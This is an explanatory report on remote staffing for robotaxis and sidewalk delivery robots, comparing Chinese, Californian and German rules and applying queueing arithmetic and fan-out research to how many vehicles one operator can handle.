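To ensure that robotaxi companies have enough remote staff, China has limited the number of vehicles per person, California has set a maximum response time, and Germany has required a particular person to be responsible for each vehicle. California also nearly adopted a limit on vehicles per person in 2026.

We can compare the rules using the invented fleet from the earlier sections, which has 1,000 cars and 25 agents. Each request takes an agent one minute, and on a bad day requests triple from 20 to 60 a minute. With no other measures, 583 cars end up stopped, and each waits about 22 minutes for an agent.

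### China's one officer for every three taxis

The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) call for a safety officer on board most automated vehicles that carry passengers or goods. The exception is fully autonomous taxis, whose operators may use remote safety officers in designated areas if the city government approves. There must be at least one remote officer for every three taxis.

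The ministry published the guidelines in December 2023 as a trial version. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated them, had seen no final version by October 2025. Local authorities may set stricter requirements.

The officers must be able to take control of a vehicle and handle emergencies, so their job is closer to remote driving than to that of Waymo's agents, who answer questions from a shared queue. The guidelines don't specify whether the three vehicles per officer are only those on the road or all those the company owns, or whether the officers counted are only those on duty or all those on the payroll. A company with 1,000 taxis and 333 officers on its payroll, for example, would have only about 79 officers on duty at any time, or one for every 13 taxis.

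If the ratio covers officers on duty and taxis on the road, it easily passes the test. The table shows how the invented fleet would perform under several ratios, assuming all staff share one queue.

| Required ratio | Agents on duty | Share of time busy on an ordinary day | Cars waiting or with an agent on the bad day | Wait on the bad day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent per 3 cars | 333 | 6% | 57 | Practically none |
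| One per 5 | 200 | 10% | 57 | Practically none |
| One per 20 | 50 | 40% | 167 | 2.3 minutes |
| One per 40 | 25 | 80% | 583 | 22 minutes |

With one agent per 40 cars, the company would comply with the law all evening even though more than half its fleet was stopped. The hypothetical fleet needs about one agent per 14 cars to keep its usual quality of service on the bad day. To calculate that figure, a regulator would need to know the request rate, the handling time and the size of the worst surge.

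The stricter ratios are expensive. Keeping 333 people on duty around the clock takes about 1,400 employees, or 1.4 per car, and they would be idle 94% of the time. Cruise had about 1.5 operations workers per car across all jobs, including cleaning and repairs.

### The stoppage in Wuhan

Extra remote staff can't help if they can't reach the cars, which may have happened in Wuhan on 31 March 2026. Police there began receiving reports at 8:57 p.m. that robotaxis from Apollo Go, run by the Chinese technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic police officer said at least 100 cars were affected. Some had stopped in the middle lanes of ring roads with traffic passing on both sides, according to The Next Web's *More than 100 Baidu robotaxis froze mid-traffic in Wuhan* (2026). Gioino (2026)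 reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours.

The police blamed the outage on a "system failure", according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). Jiemian's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* reports that an automated message in one car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, also thought a communication breakdown was the likely cause.

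That explanation fits the length of the stoppage better than a shortage of remote staff does. If Baidu was keeping to the ministry's ratio, 100 cars had at least 34 officers. At ten minutes per car, those officers could have dealt with all 100 in about half an hour. Passengers who waited two hours were probably in cars that nobody could restart remotely, so they had to wait for staff to drive out to them, and the ministry's ratio does not cover those staff.

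A few weeks later, Beijing suspended new permits for autonomous vehicles, Gioino reports. The suspension limits how many cars can stop at once, but the staffing ratio does not appear to have changed.

### The ratio that California dropped

In the spring of 2026, California's legislature considered a ratio as strict as China's. SB 1246, a bill by State Senator Dave Cortese, would have required one remote assistant or remote driver for every three driverless passenger vehicles "at all times", so off-duty employees could not have counted toward the ratio.

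The Senate Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) found that researchers disagreed on how many vehicles one remote assistant should support. Studies' recommendations ranged from one assistant per two vehicles to one per 12, while the committee's staff estimated that Waymo had about one per 40. An amendment to *SB 1246* then relaxed the requirement to one per five.

Five is at the low end of the range one experiment recommended. The Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) describes a study by Bogg and Birrell, who found that one person could best supervise five to seven vehicles and could cope with nine for a short time. People who had only three tended to micromanage, mistaking normal driving for trouble and taking over when they didn't need to. But the study tested only the task of watching vehicles, which Waymo's agents don't do, so it is of little use for estimating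 how many cars they can support. It is more relevant to China's remote safety officers, and it suggests that three taxis each may be too few to hold their attention.

The union SEIU sponsored the bill, and firefighters and highway patrol officers supported it. They pointed to the San Francisco blackout, when one emergency call spent 53 minutes on hold. SEIU also argued that because driverless cars replace human drivers in the United States, the new jobs, including remote assistance, should be there too. This concern for employment could justify more agents than waiting times alone would.

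#### The case against a fixed number

Tesla, Zoox, Nuro and Aurora were among the opponents. The Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association argued that the legislature should not write staffing ratios into statute, and should first see how a new 30-second rule for emergency calls worked. The Assembly committee agreed in June and recommended removing the ratio. It reasoned that driverless vehicles will keep improving, so a ratio based on the vehicles of 2026 would soon be out of date.

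In *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026), the Reason Foundation, a free-market think tank, objected that the bill's staffing ratio was not tied to performance measures such as requests per hour, trip or mile. It also pointed out that the bill treated remote drivers and remote assistants alike, though their jobs are very different.

On ordinary days the industry is right. Suppose better software cuts the invented fleet's requests by 80%. The load falls from 20 to 4, and seven agents can give slightly better service than 25 did before. Under a law requiring one agent per five cars, the company would still need 200 agents, so it would save nothing on agents by making its cars need less help.

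A company that needs fewer agents on ordinary days will probably employ fewer, which leaves it less able to handle a surge. If a blackout still made the improved cars send 60 requests a minute, seven agents would face the same surge that overwhelmed 25. The queue would grow until 883 of the 1,000 cars were stopped, and a new request would then wait about two hours. Better software may also shrink the surge, as Waymo hopes its changes for traffic signals that have lost power will. But a regulator can't assume that rare problems will shrink as fast as common ones, since engineers see far fewer examples of them.

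Performance measures like those the Reason Foundation mentions would avoid many of the faults of a ratio. But they depend on regulators getting figures that all seven companies refused to give Senator Markey. An inspector can at least check a ratio by counting people and cars.

### Thirty seconds for emergency calls

The rule that the industry wanted to try first comes from AB 1777, a 2024 California law that took effect on 1 July 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), a page on a legislation-tracking site, reproduces the law's text. A company that runs cars without a human on board must keep a dedicated telephone line for police, firefighters and dispatchers, and must answer within 30 seconds. Each robotaxi must also have a voice link that lets an official standing beside it reach a person within 30 seconds. Whoever answers must be able to immobilise the car, let the official move it, or make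 it move as the official directs.

Meeting this standard takes few staff. During the blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers called Waymo 31 times in about five hours, or roughly six times an hour. If each call had taken ten minutes of work, the calls would have kept about one person busy. By Erlang's formula, four people who did nothing else could have answered 98% of such calls immediately.

It also doesn't cover the cars' own requests. On the bad day, the invented fleet sends up to 3,600 requests an hour, and the company could answer every fire captain within seconds while 583 cars were stopped in the road. An official who gets through can have one car moved ahead of the others, which may be vital if it is blocking an ambulance, but the rest of the queue doesn't change.

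The telephone rule could even lengthen the cars' queue if the same staff answer calls and handle requests from the cars, as some of Waymo's staff apparently do. If the hypothetical company moved four of its 25 agents from cars to telephones, the number of stopped cars would rise from 583 to 650, and their wait from 22 minutes to 30. The Assembly committee dropped the staffing rule for cars while it waited to see the results of the telephone rule.

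Another provision of AB 1777 could do more on such a day. Emergency officials can send a company a message naming an area to avoid, and the company must pass the instruction to its fleet within two minutes. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* explains that cars already inside the area must leave and no others may enter. The instruction applies to many cars at once and needs few agents, but a car waiting for advice at a blocked junction may be unable to leave until someone answers it.

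#### The state's rules for remote assistants

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated its vehicle rules in April 2026. The rules for test vehicles, *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require a company to describe to the DMV how it decides how many agents need to be available at a given time, but they do not set a number. The company must also explain what triggers a request and how it assigns requests, and report its response times and its average and maximum latency.

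Agents may answer only the types of request that the company has trained and certified them to handle, as at Waymo. Each agent must hold a valid driver's licence, so the few unlicensed agents at Motional could not assist test cars in California. The company must record where each licence was issued, but the rule for remote assistants doesn't require an American one.

Requiring companies to explain their staffing could be more useful than setting a ratio, because the department can ask what a plan assumes about blackouts and floods. But a company can describe a poor plan easily too, so the rule will matter only if the department's staff know enough about queues to challenge it. If they find a problem, they can now limit the company's hours and area or cut the number of cars it may run each day, so they no longer have to choose between suspending its permit and doing nothing. Cutting the number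 of cars would also shorten waits during a blackout or flood.

### A duty to respond "immediately" from 2028

SB 1246 became law on 30 September 2026 without its staffing ratio. From 1 July 2028, a company must have enough staff to "immediately respond to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested". It must also secure enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions it considers possible in its own planning.

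The wording seems broad enough to cover a car's request as well as a firefighter's call. A company could argue for a narrower reading because the sentence appears among the rules for the emergency telephone line. But the sentence excuses companies when a wider telecommunications failure cuts a vehicle's mobile connection, and that exception makes most sense if the duty includes helping cars.

Read literally, this rule fits the problem best. The invented company would need about 69 agents on the bad day instead of 25, and could use fewer as its software improved. But the law doesn't define "immediately". No team can guarantee that a request never waits, and even with 69 agents about a fifth of requests would wait a few seconds. Someone will have to decide what delay is acceptable and how to measure it.

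Whether the rule has any effect could depend on the period over which response times are measured. The hypothetical fleet sends about 10.5 million requests a year, and a five-hour surge adds at most 18,000, or under 0.2% of the total. A company could leave all of these surge requests waiting for many minutes and still truthfully report that it answered more than 99% of the year's requests within a minute. A standard meant to prevent another blackout would have to apply to the worst hour of the year.

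Unlike a fixed staffing ratio, a response-time rule also gives companies a reason to make their cars request help less often, because the rule applies only to requests that the cars send. Engineers could do this by improving the software, which would benefit everyone. They could also raise the threshold for requesting help, so that cars proceed in situations where they used to request it.

#### Weak enforcement for the cars' queue

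The law lets cities sue over some violations, with penalties of up to $5,000 for failing to send a technician to a stranded car. The penalty rises to $10,000 for each car that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official has requested a technician. These penalties do not cover slow answers to the cars' requests. The duty to answer promptly is in another part of the vehicle code, where the main sanction is that the DMV cannot renew or expand a company's permit unless the company certifies that it complies.

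Companies must send the DMV quarterly records of technicians' response times and of how they handled emergencies and stranded cars, and the DMV must publish summaries. Earlier versions of the bill also required records of how many remote assistants were working, but the final law does not, so outsiders still won't be able to calculate the staffing ratio. The law also doesn't stop Waymo from using agents in the Philippines, because only remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California.

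#### People who go to the car

SB 1246 does cover the field staff who would have been needed in Wuhan. Companies must dispatch a technician immediately when a stuck car needs someone on site. The required arrival time is still undecided. The first version of the bill allowed ten minutes, and a later version allowed 20 minutes in at least 90% of cases. Opponents quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246* (2026) replied that some Californian highways have more than 60 miles between exits, and that the average commute in Los Angeles takes nearly 32 minutes. The legislature left the DMV to write guidelines by July 2028, taking into account whether a company has enough technicians to handle several incidents at once.

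Companies must also tell local emergency dispatchers where their cars are when a failure in a shared system immobilises a substantial number of them. An earlier draft covered any event that might affect several cars. In *SB 1246* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance warned that this could overload emergency officials with notices about minor incidents. Like remote staff, dispatchers are few and shared, and they were already unusually busy on the day of the blackout.

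It is unclear whether a blackout would count as such a failure, because a company could blame the dark traffic signals and a city could blame the confirmation rule that all the cars shared.

### Germany's technical supervision

Since July 2021, German law has allowed driverless vehicles on public roads, each within an operating area that the authorities have approved. The law relies on a person called the technical supervision (*Technische Aufsicht*).

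A vehicle that could continue only by breaking a traffic rule must put itself into a minimal risk condition and propose possible manoeuvres to the technical supervision, according to clauses quoted by Fischer (2025), a transport researcher at the German Aerospace Center. For example, a car stuck behind a delivery van, with a solid line to its left, would stop and suggest a way round. May Mobility's agents similarly approve exceptions that the vehicle proposes.

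These clauses don't limit how many vehicles a supervisor can oversee or how long the supervisor can take to answer. They do set part of the call threshold, which American companies choose for themselves. If a flood or a police cordon left hundreds of cars with no lawful way forward, each would have to stop and ask for help, however busy the supervisors were. With 25 supervisors each responsible for 40 cars, and the usual tripling of requests, the same 583 of the 1,000 cars would end up stopped, because each request would still take a supervisor a minute.

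Clear responsibility may improve supervisors' answers, since people who have to justify a decision have a reason to look carefully, but it could also slow them down. A company might be tempted to assign each supervisor a fixed set of cars to make responsibility clear. In the invented fleet, if 25 supervisors had 40 cars each, 80% of requests would have to wait even on an ordinary day, and the average wait over all requests would be four minutes. If the same supervisors shared one queue, the average would be 2.5 seconds. The company could keep the shared queue and establish responsibility by recording who answered each request.

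Germany approves each operating area individually, so the authorities can ask about staffing before a service starts. According to an overview by the Bundestag's research service (2026), EU type approval, which is valid in every member state, covers driverless vehicles only in small series of up to 1,500. This limit may also keep fleets in Germany small.

### The federal bill that could override California

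A federal law could replace California's rules before the requirement for immediate responses takes effect. The SELF DRIVE Act (HR 7390), introduced in the US House of Representatives in February 2026, would create a national framework for driverless vehicles. The version that the Senate Judiciary Committee examined in April would have expressly overridden all state and local laws on these vehicles. The committee called it speculative whether Congress would ever pass the bill or keep that clause in the final text. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

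Federal law limits what states can require of a vehicle's design. The Assembly transportation committee thought this might rule out parts of SB 1246 as it then stood, particularly the plan for the highway patrol to set design requirements for manual override systems. It raised no such objection to the staffing ratio, which concerns how a company runs its service. States can therefore probably still regulate the number of agents or how quickly they respond, unless Congress decides otherwise.

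## Sidewalk delivery robots and their remote operators

Sidewalk delivery robots carry meals and groceries along pavements, usually at little more than walking pace. The companies that run them also share a few remote operators among many machines, but a stopped robot causes less trouble than a stopped robotaxi because nobody is inside it and pedestrians can usually walk round it. Operators also routinely drive these robots remotely, which most American robotaxi companies rule out.

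Low speed makes remote driving less dangerous. During a signal delay of 300 milliseconds, a robot moving at 5 km/h travels about 0.4 metres, compared with 1.3 metres for a car at 10 mph. The newest robot from Woowa Brothers, which runs the South Korean delivery platform Baemin, weighs less than 100 kilograms and has a top speed of 15 km/h (Ko, 2026, *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot*).

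Stopping can still cause problems. Food gets cold, and a robot on a narrow pavement can leave a wheelchair user no way past. Bystanders sometimes do the operator's job. *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* (Rojas, 2026) describes research on online videos in which seven pedestrians pushed a stuck robot. A robot that stops halfway across a road may be hit, so getting help before it leaves the kerb is much better.

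### The 99.2% figure from Seoul

In December 2026 Woowa Brothers announced that its robots cover 99.2% of their distance without human intervention. The figure comes from the company's own records of a commercial service. *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help* (Lee, 2026) reports the company's results, which don't include the number or causes of interventions.

The robots deliver from a Baemin grocery store in Seoul's Gangnam district. The service began in February 2025 with four robots and now has more than 20. They operate 14 hours a day within about 2.5 km of the store. Together they drive more than 7,000 km a month, up from 56 km at launch, and have driven over 40,000 km so far, according to 변 (2026) in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*. Humans help with the remaining 0.8% of the driving, which at the current rate is about 56 km a month, as much as the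 whole fleet drove at launch.

According to Rojas's headline, remote staff steer the robots through "every crosswalk, jam and stuck wheel", but the company's figures make that unlikely for crosswalks. Humans help with 8 metres in every kilometre. In a pilot elsewhere in Gangnam, robots crossed two or three crosswalks on the way to a delivery, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Delivery Robots Operate on Teheran-ro in Gangnam-gu*. If a Woowa robot crosses two roads, each 15 metres wide, on a 1.25 km trip, crossings make up 2.4% of its distance, three times the share that humans help with. Operators may still approve crossings that the robots then make on their own, and the company may count that distance as unaided.

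*Learning to Navigate Sidewalks in Outdoor Environments* (2021) describes an experiment that gives a better idea of what causes interventions. Supervisors constantly watched a robot and took over when, for example, it came too close to people or left the pavement and did not recover. Driveways, where the pavement slopes down to let cars in, were a main cause. Slow or noisy GPS signals also led the robot off the pavement, and it had particular trouble on two routes. Software has improved much since then, so the results can't be used to fill in the missing numbers for Seoul, but they suggest that problems are concentrated in certain places, some of which a company can mark on a map.

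### Distance, time and trips

The headline of Lee's article presents the share of distance robots travel unaided, 99.2%, as a share of journeys. The two shares would be about equal only if operators drove a few robots for their entire trips. If operators help with a short stretch of many trips, far fewer than 99.2% of journeys are unaided.

The calculation below shows how much this affects staffing. The 56 km a month is Woowa's figure, and the other inputs are invented. Suppose the average trip is 2.5 km out and back, so the fleet makes 2,800 trips a month, and robots average 5 km/h when driving themselves. An operator takes 18 seconds to understand the scene and then drives at 3 km/h. One operator is on duty for 14 hours a day, 30 days a month.

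| | Many short interventions | A few long ones |
|---|---|---|
| Distance driven in each | 10 metres | 560 metres |
| Interventions a month | 5,600 | 100 |
| Operator's time for each | 30 seconds | 11.5 minutes |
| Trips that get help | Possibly all, at two interventions each | Under 4% |
| Operator's total time a month | 47 hours | 19 hours |
| Requests that find the operator busy | 11% | 5% |
| Average wait for those requests | 34 seconds | 12 minutes |

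The waits are calculated with Erlang's formula. The short interventions take more than twice as much of the operator's time in total as the long ones, but they cause little delay because the operator is soon free again. With the long ones, the operator is idle more than 95% of the time, but a robot that calls while the operator is busy waits 12 minutes. That is about half the average time for a Baemin robot delivery, which is about 25 minutes according to 전 (2026), in *장마철에도 25분만에 '띵동'…로봇, 배달시장 '게임체인저' 부상*.

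A company with short interventions needs one person who can switch quickly between robots, while a company with long interventions also needs a second person on standby. The second person would cut the share of requests that wait to about one in a thousand but would have almost nothing to do, so it makes sense to give them another job they can drop at short notice, such as maintaining the robots.

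At 5 km/h, the fleet spends about 1,400 hours a month moving, and operators would be helping for about 3.3% of that time in the first case and 1.4% in the second. Some help adds no distance. If operators spent 20 minutes trying to free each of 50 robots with stuck wheels, that would add 17 hours of work a month, and the company could still report 99.2%.

### Watching robots and answering their requests

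Companies' statements about robots per operator describe different jobs.

| Company | What the operator does | Robots per operator |
|---|---|---|
| Woowa Brothers, at launch in 2025 | Watches continuously | 2 or 3 |
| Woowa Brothers, April 2026 | Not specified | 10 or more |
| Woowa Brothers, December 2026 | Handles tasks when a robot needs help | More than 20 |
| Serve Robotics | Watches live video | Up to 6 at a time, up to 20 in a day |
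| Coco Robotics | Steps in for unusual situations | Several at a time, as a goal |

The figures for Serve, a large American operator, come from a video report on Dailymotion. Serve's limit of six robots at a time is close to the five to seven vehicles that Bogg and Birrell found one person could best supervise. Serve's 20 robots a day are spread over a shift, so the figure is not comparable with Woowa's 20. Sacra's *One Operator Manages Many Robots* gives Coco's goal and describes plans to reassign operators across robots, and even countries, when they would otherwise be idle.

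Woowa attributes its improvement to a system that gives operators specific tasks only when a robot needs help. It also reports that interventions per delivery have fallen to about an eighth of their initial level. The change from watching robots to handling these tasks probably matters more than the fall in interventions. Monthly distance has grown about 125-fold and distance per order by 17%, so deliveries have risen roughly a hundredfold. Operators therefore intervene about 13 times as often in total as they did at launch, while the fleet has grown only fivefold. If Woowa still needed one person to watch every two or three robots, better software alone would have saved it very little labour.

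The advantage of watching is that a person may notice trouble that the software doesn't. Software presumably won't request help with a problem it doesn't recognise. In Los Angeles, a Serve robot repeatedly bumped into a man's mobility scooter. Rojas reports that, according to Serve, nobody was controlling the robot remotely, and a system meant to give way to pedestrians had instead put it in his path.

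But a remote operator is a weak safeguard too. Alliance of CEOs quotes Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, as arguing that a company relying on remote operators for safety needs a perfectly reliable mobile network and operators who never make mistakes. The robot therefore has to be able to stop safely by itself if the network fails or the operator makes a mistake.

#### What 20 robots per operator means

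Woowa has about 20 robots, so its ratio may mean only that one person can look after the whole service. It doesn't show how many robots that person could handle in a larger fleet. The robots are also idle much of the time. Together they travel 7,000 km a month, or about 17 km for every hour of service. At an average of 5 km/h, only three or four are moving at a typical moment, though presumably more are at dinner time.

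A company also needs at least one operator on duty, however little help its robots need. Staying open 98 hours a week takes at least three full-time employees, and someone has to cover breaks. In a larger fleet, each operator can support more robots. With the short interventions in the example above, 3,000 robots would need about 22 operators on duty, or one for every 136 robots, to keep the share of requests that wait about the same. Starship Technologies has more than 3,000 robots in about 300 places, according to the interview *2~3년뒤 로봇배달 대중화* (전, 2026). In the same interview, Kim Byung-oh, the head of Woowa's robotics lab, says robot delivery should be profitable in South Korea with 2,000 to 3,000 robots.

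Better software can also raise the number of deliveries without reducing the number of operators. Rojas reports that Serve's new navigation software has cut interventions by a third and, in difficult, crowded places, raised speeds by more than 50%. Suppose the cut is per kilometre and applies equally in those places. A robot there would need help two thirds as often per kilometre but drive about 1.5 times as far in an hour, so it would need help about as often per hour as before. Serve would need as many operators for the same number of robots on those streets, but each operator would support more deliveries.

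#### People on the street

A ratio of robots to remote operators leaves out anyone who walks behind the robots. For *Is Robot Labor Labor?* (Cheon and Shin, 2026), researchers spent more than 120 hours over two weeks following delivery robots in two Seoul districts. They also interviewed field operators, shop workers and people who shared the pavement with the robots.

People in casual clothes and face masks, carrying smartphones and controllers, followed robots that appeared autonomous. They adjusted the robots' routes and speeds and fixed faults. During deliveries they hid in nearby buildings and came out only if a customer struggled to collect an order. In the mornings they manually drove the robots to their standby positions. Shop staff also had new work, such as loading the robots and splitting large orders between them. These observations may not apply to Woowa's service, but they show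 that a robot can look autonomous and still take up a worker's time.

A 2022 South Korean exemption for delivery robot trials required a person on site with a driving licence to be the robot's designated driver, so that someone would be liable for accidents, according to Smart City Korea's *Self-driving delivery robot service* (2022). South Korea also used to require one person on site for each robot in such trials. The government decided to drop that requirement after robot companies complained that it kept their fleets small, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Lift Delivery Robot Regulations...Removal of On-site Personnel Accompaniment Requirement*. Without that change, companies would have needed remote operators in addition to on-site staff, instead of using one operator to replace several on-site workers.

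### Crossings that staff can plan for

Remote operators often help robots cross roads, and a robot's route shows where it will cross, so these requests for help are predictable. *CostNav* (2025), a benchmark for the economic cost of robot navigation, lists intersections and blocked paths among the situations where operators assist. Woowa's earlier Dilly Drive robot stopped at crosswalks used by vehicles, where a video system in the apartment complex controlled it in real time, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Delivery Robot from Baemin Navigates Apartment Complex*. The Spoon noted that when Serve announced that its robots could complete deliveries without human help, the company's video showed a human driver stepping in at a crosswalk light.

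A robot travelling at 5 km/h will reach a crossing 250 metres away in about three minutes. The company's software can reserve an operator for that moment and show them the camera view shortly before. If two robots are due at different crossings at the same time, the software can slow one down or hold it at the shop for half a minute.

Suppose a fleet makes 60 crossings an hour that need an operator, and each takes 30 seconds. One operator is then busy half the time. If the robots arrive at random, half of them wait, for a minute on average. If the software spaces their arrivals one minute apart, none of them wait, and the operator has 30 seconds free between crossings for other requests.

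Real robots won't keep to such a timetable exactly, because pedestrians and traffic lights delay them. If their arrival times are often off by a minute or more, most of the benefit disappears. Traffic lights also bunch robots together, since several may wait at the same junction and get a green signal at once. But a robot still at the kerb can safely wait for the next green, so an operator can postpone its crossing to help with something urgent.

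Other requests come without warning. Fortune (2025) describes a Serve robot that froze in front of a pet baby goat, which its training had not prepared it for. As software gets better at crossing roads, companies will get fewer requests, but a larger share of them will be surprises like this that they can't schedule.

Bad weather makes many robots need help at once. Kim wants robots to take the orders that human riders avoid, including those in bad weather, so orders may rise when pavements are hardest to drive on. 전 reports that Woowa's average delivery time stayed at about 25 minutes during the July 2026 rainy season, which suggests that its staff coped with ordinary rain, although an average doesn't show how long the longest waits were. A company can also schedule a second operator when rain is forecast.

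## How many robots one operator can handle, and which to help first

Serve lets one person watch up to six delivery robots at a time, while Woowa assigns one person more than 20, which send a request when they need help. Since the early 2000s, researchers have tried to predict such numbers from measurements of robots and people. They have also studied which robot to help when several need it, a choice that gets harder as the number of robots grows. Most of this work assumes that the robots' skills are fixed, but *Fleet-DAgger* (2022) allocates human help among robots that are still learning.

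### Neglect time and interaction time

*Fan-out* is the number of robots that one person can run at once. It depends on how long a robot does well with nobody attending to it, its *neglect time* (NT), and on how long a person needs to give it new instructions or get it out of trouble, the *interaction time* (IT). Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy. The usual formula is

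fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT

Suppose a robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. Each ten-minute cycle takes one minute of the operator's time, so the operator can keep (9 + 1) / 1 = 10 such robots going by helping them in turn. The hypothetical robotaxis in the earlier sections need one minute of help in every 50, so their fan-out is 50.

The formula counts a robot as working while the operator helps it. That suits a robot that keeps moving during the exchange, but a robotaxi usually stands still until the advice arrives. In that case, only nine of the ten robots are working at any moment. In their 2004 study *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood allow for both cases by including the share of interaction time during which the robot is also active. They give the example of an ordinary car, which moves nearly all the time its driver is steering but has a fan-out of one because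 the driver can hardly neglect it.

### Waiting, and getting to know the scene

Ten is an upper limit because it assumes the robots stop one after another on a perfect timetable. When requests come at random, some arrive close together, as they do for robotaxis, and the operator can't use earlier idle time to handle them.

The operator also needs time to understand each new scene. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking on all the robots and picking one, working out what that robot was trying to do and what has gone wrong, deciding on a solution, and entering the command. An operator with only one robot mostly does the last two. They expected the first two, which come from having several robots, to take longer as the number of robots grows.

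The table shows how much waiting and scene-reading reduce the number of working robots in the example. It assumes that the nine minutes and the one minute are averages of randomly varying times, and that a robot stands still from the moment it needs help until the help ends.

| Robots | Working on average, one minute of help | Average wait for help | Working on average, 1½ minutes of help | Average wait for help |
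|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.3 | 31 seconds | 3.8 | 1.2 minutes |
| 10 | 7.5 | 2 minutes | 5.7 | 5.2 minutes |
| 15 | 8.8 | 5.3 minutes | 6.0 | 12 minutes |

With ten robots, if each request for help takes one minute, an average of 7.5 robots are working. If the operator needs another half minute to understand each scene, the formula gives a fan-out of 7 instead of 10, and only 5.7 of the ten robots are working. Adding five more robots then barely increases the number working and more than doubles the wait for help.

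Several operators sharing a queue would lose less time to waiting, for the same reason that a large pool of robotaxi agents does. But sharing a queue would not shorten the extra half minute, and may lengthen it, because the operator who takes a request is less likely to have dealt with that robot before.

### Races in simulated mazes

Olsen and Wood tested fan-out with simulated robots that searched a maze for hidden targets. Players dragged a marker to the place where each robot should go. Simple robots stopped at the first obstacle. Bouncing robots tried to get around obstacles but got trapped in dead ends, and planning robots worked out a path around all the obstacles within sensor range.

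The first volunteers got the same pay regardless of how well they did, and some hardly tried. Olsen and Wood then held races with cash prizes for groups of eight. Each player had 18 robots, more than anyone was likely to need, and they measured how many were moving on average.

| Type of robot | 35% obstacles | 22% obstacles | 35% obstacles, low-resolution screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.5 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
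| Bouncing | 2.9 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| Planning | 5.1 | 9.1 | 4.0 |

With the same controls, one person could run one to nine robots, depending on the robots' software, the density of obstacles and the screen. The maze didn't fit on the low-resolution screen, so players had to scroll. A ratio of robots to operators that works on one street may therefore fail on another, and Woowa's figure of more than 20 robots is for one district of Seoul.

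In another race, tripling the speed of the simple robots cut their fan-out from 2.5 to 0.9 because they ran into obstacles sooner. Players could not keep even one of the fast robots moving all the time.

Olsen and Wood could not measure interaction time directly, since most of it is thinking, so they estimated it by dividing the average time a robot stayed active by the measured fan-out. All three types of robot had the same controls, so their estimates should be roughly equal if the formula is right. In the dense maze they were 3.1, 2.8 and 2.9, which is good, though indirect, support. When they varied the speed of the bouncing robots, the estimate was about 40% higher for players running 4.4 robots than for players running 1.6. This would be expected if watching and switching take more effort with more robots.

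Neglect time depends on the person as well as the robot. Olsen and Wood first measured it as how long a robot could run by itself before it got stuck, but these figures were much too high. Players stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they set nearby goals for robots they didn't trust. The robots in the study never crashed, and people probably trust real robots less because real ones break things.

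### Where extra robots stop helping

A moving robot isn't necessarily doing anything useful, so *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots* (Crandall and Cummings, 2007) measured results instead of movement. Twelve people ran teams of two, four, six and eight simulated robots. Each team had eight minutes to collect objects from a maze and get out before the maze blew up. To pick up an object, the operator had to find a city on a map of the United States, a stand-in for jobs such as inspecting a camera image. The score was the number of objects collected minus the number of robots still inside at the end.

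The number of objects collected rose with team size up to six robots, then levelled off. Teams of six and eight brought out only about three more objects than teams of two. They reached objects deeper in the maze but also left more robots behind. Crandall and Cummings concluded that the best team size was between four and six, depending on how much a lost robot matters compared with an extra object.

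They then checked whether the fan-out formula would have predicted this. Its prediction was different for each team size they took the measurements from, even though the robots were identical, because neglect time varied. With two robots, people had time to keep changing the robots' routes, which cut the neglect periods short. With eight, people gave each robot a distant goal and left it alone. A company that measures neglect time in a small pilot could therefore underestimate how many robots its staff can run.

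A version of the formula that includes waiting time (WT) was more consistent:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1

However, its predictions were all too low, probably because it counts a robot's waiting time as time the operator spends on that robot, when the operator is helping another one. In the example with ten robots and a two-minute wait, it gives 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4, though seven or eight of the ten are working.

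Interaction time hardly changed with the size of the team, and was on average 2.3 seconds shorter with eight robots than with two. This seems to contradict Olsen and Wood's idea that switching between robots takes longer in a bigger team. The display may explain the result, since it marked every robot that needed attention and showed why, which would have helped operators pick up where they had left off more quickly.

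Crandall and Cummings used simulations to estimate which robot was best to help at each moment, and found that operators picked that robot less often as the team grew. Larger teams therefore did worse partly because the operator was busy with the wrong robot. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control*, Crandall, Cummings and colleagues (2011) later studied where operators should direct their attention, and warned that attending to urgent tasks too late could be catastrophic.

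### Studies of automated cars

The maze studies combined watching and helping, but recent experiments with cars separate them. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (Bogg and Birrell, 2025) tested how many cars one person can supervise by having 24 people watch three to nine simulated cars drive around Coventry. When a car looked stuck, they handed it to an imaginary remote operator and kept watching the others. The best range was five to seven cars, and within it people were most aware of what the cars were doing when they watched five.

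Accounts differ on how well people monitored nine cars. The study's abstract reports that they could manage temporary surges to nine without doing significantly worse, but Coventry University's announcement, *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025), reports that performance fell considerably at nine. Each trial lasted only 15 minutes, so even the more favourable account doesn't show that anyone could watch nine cars for a whole shift.

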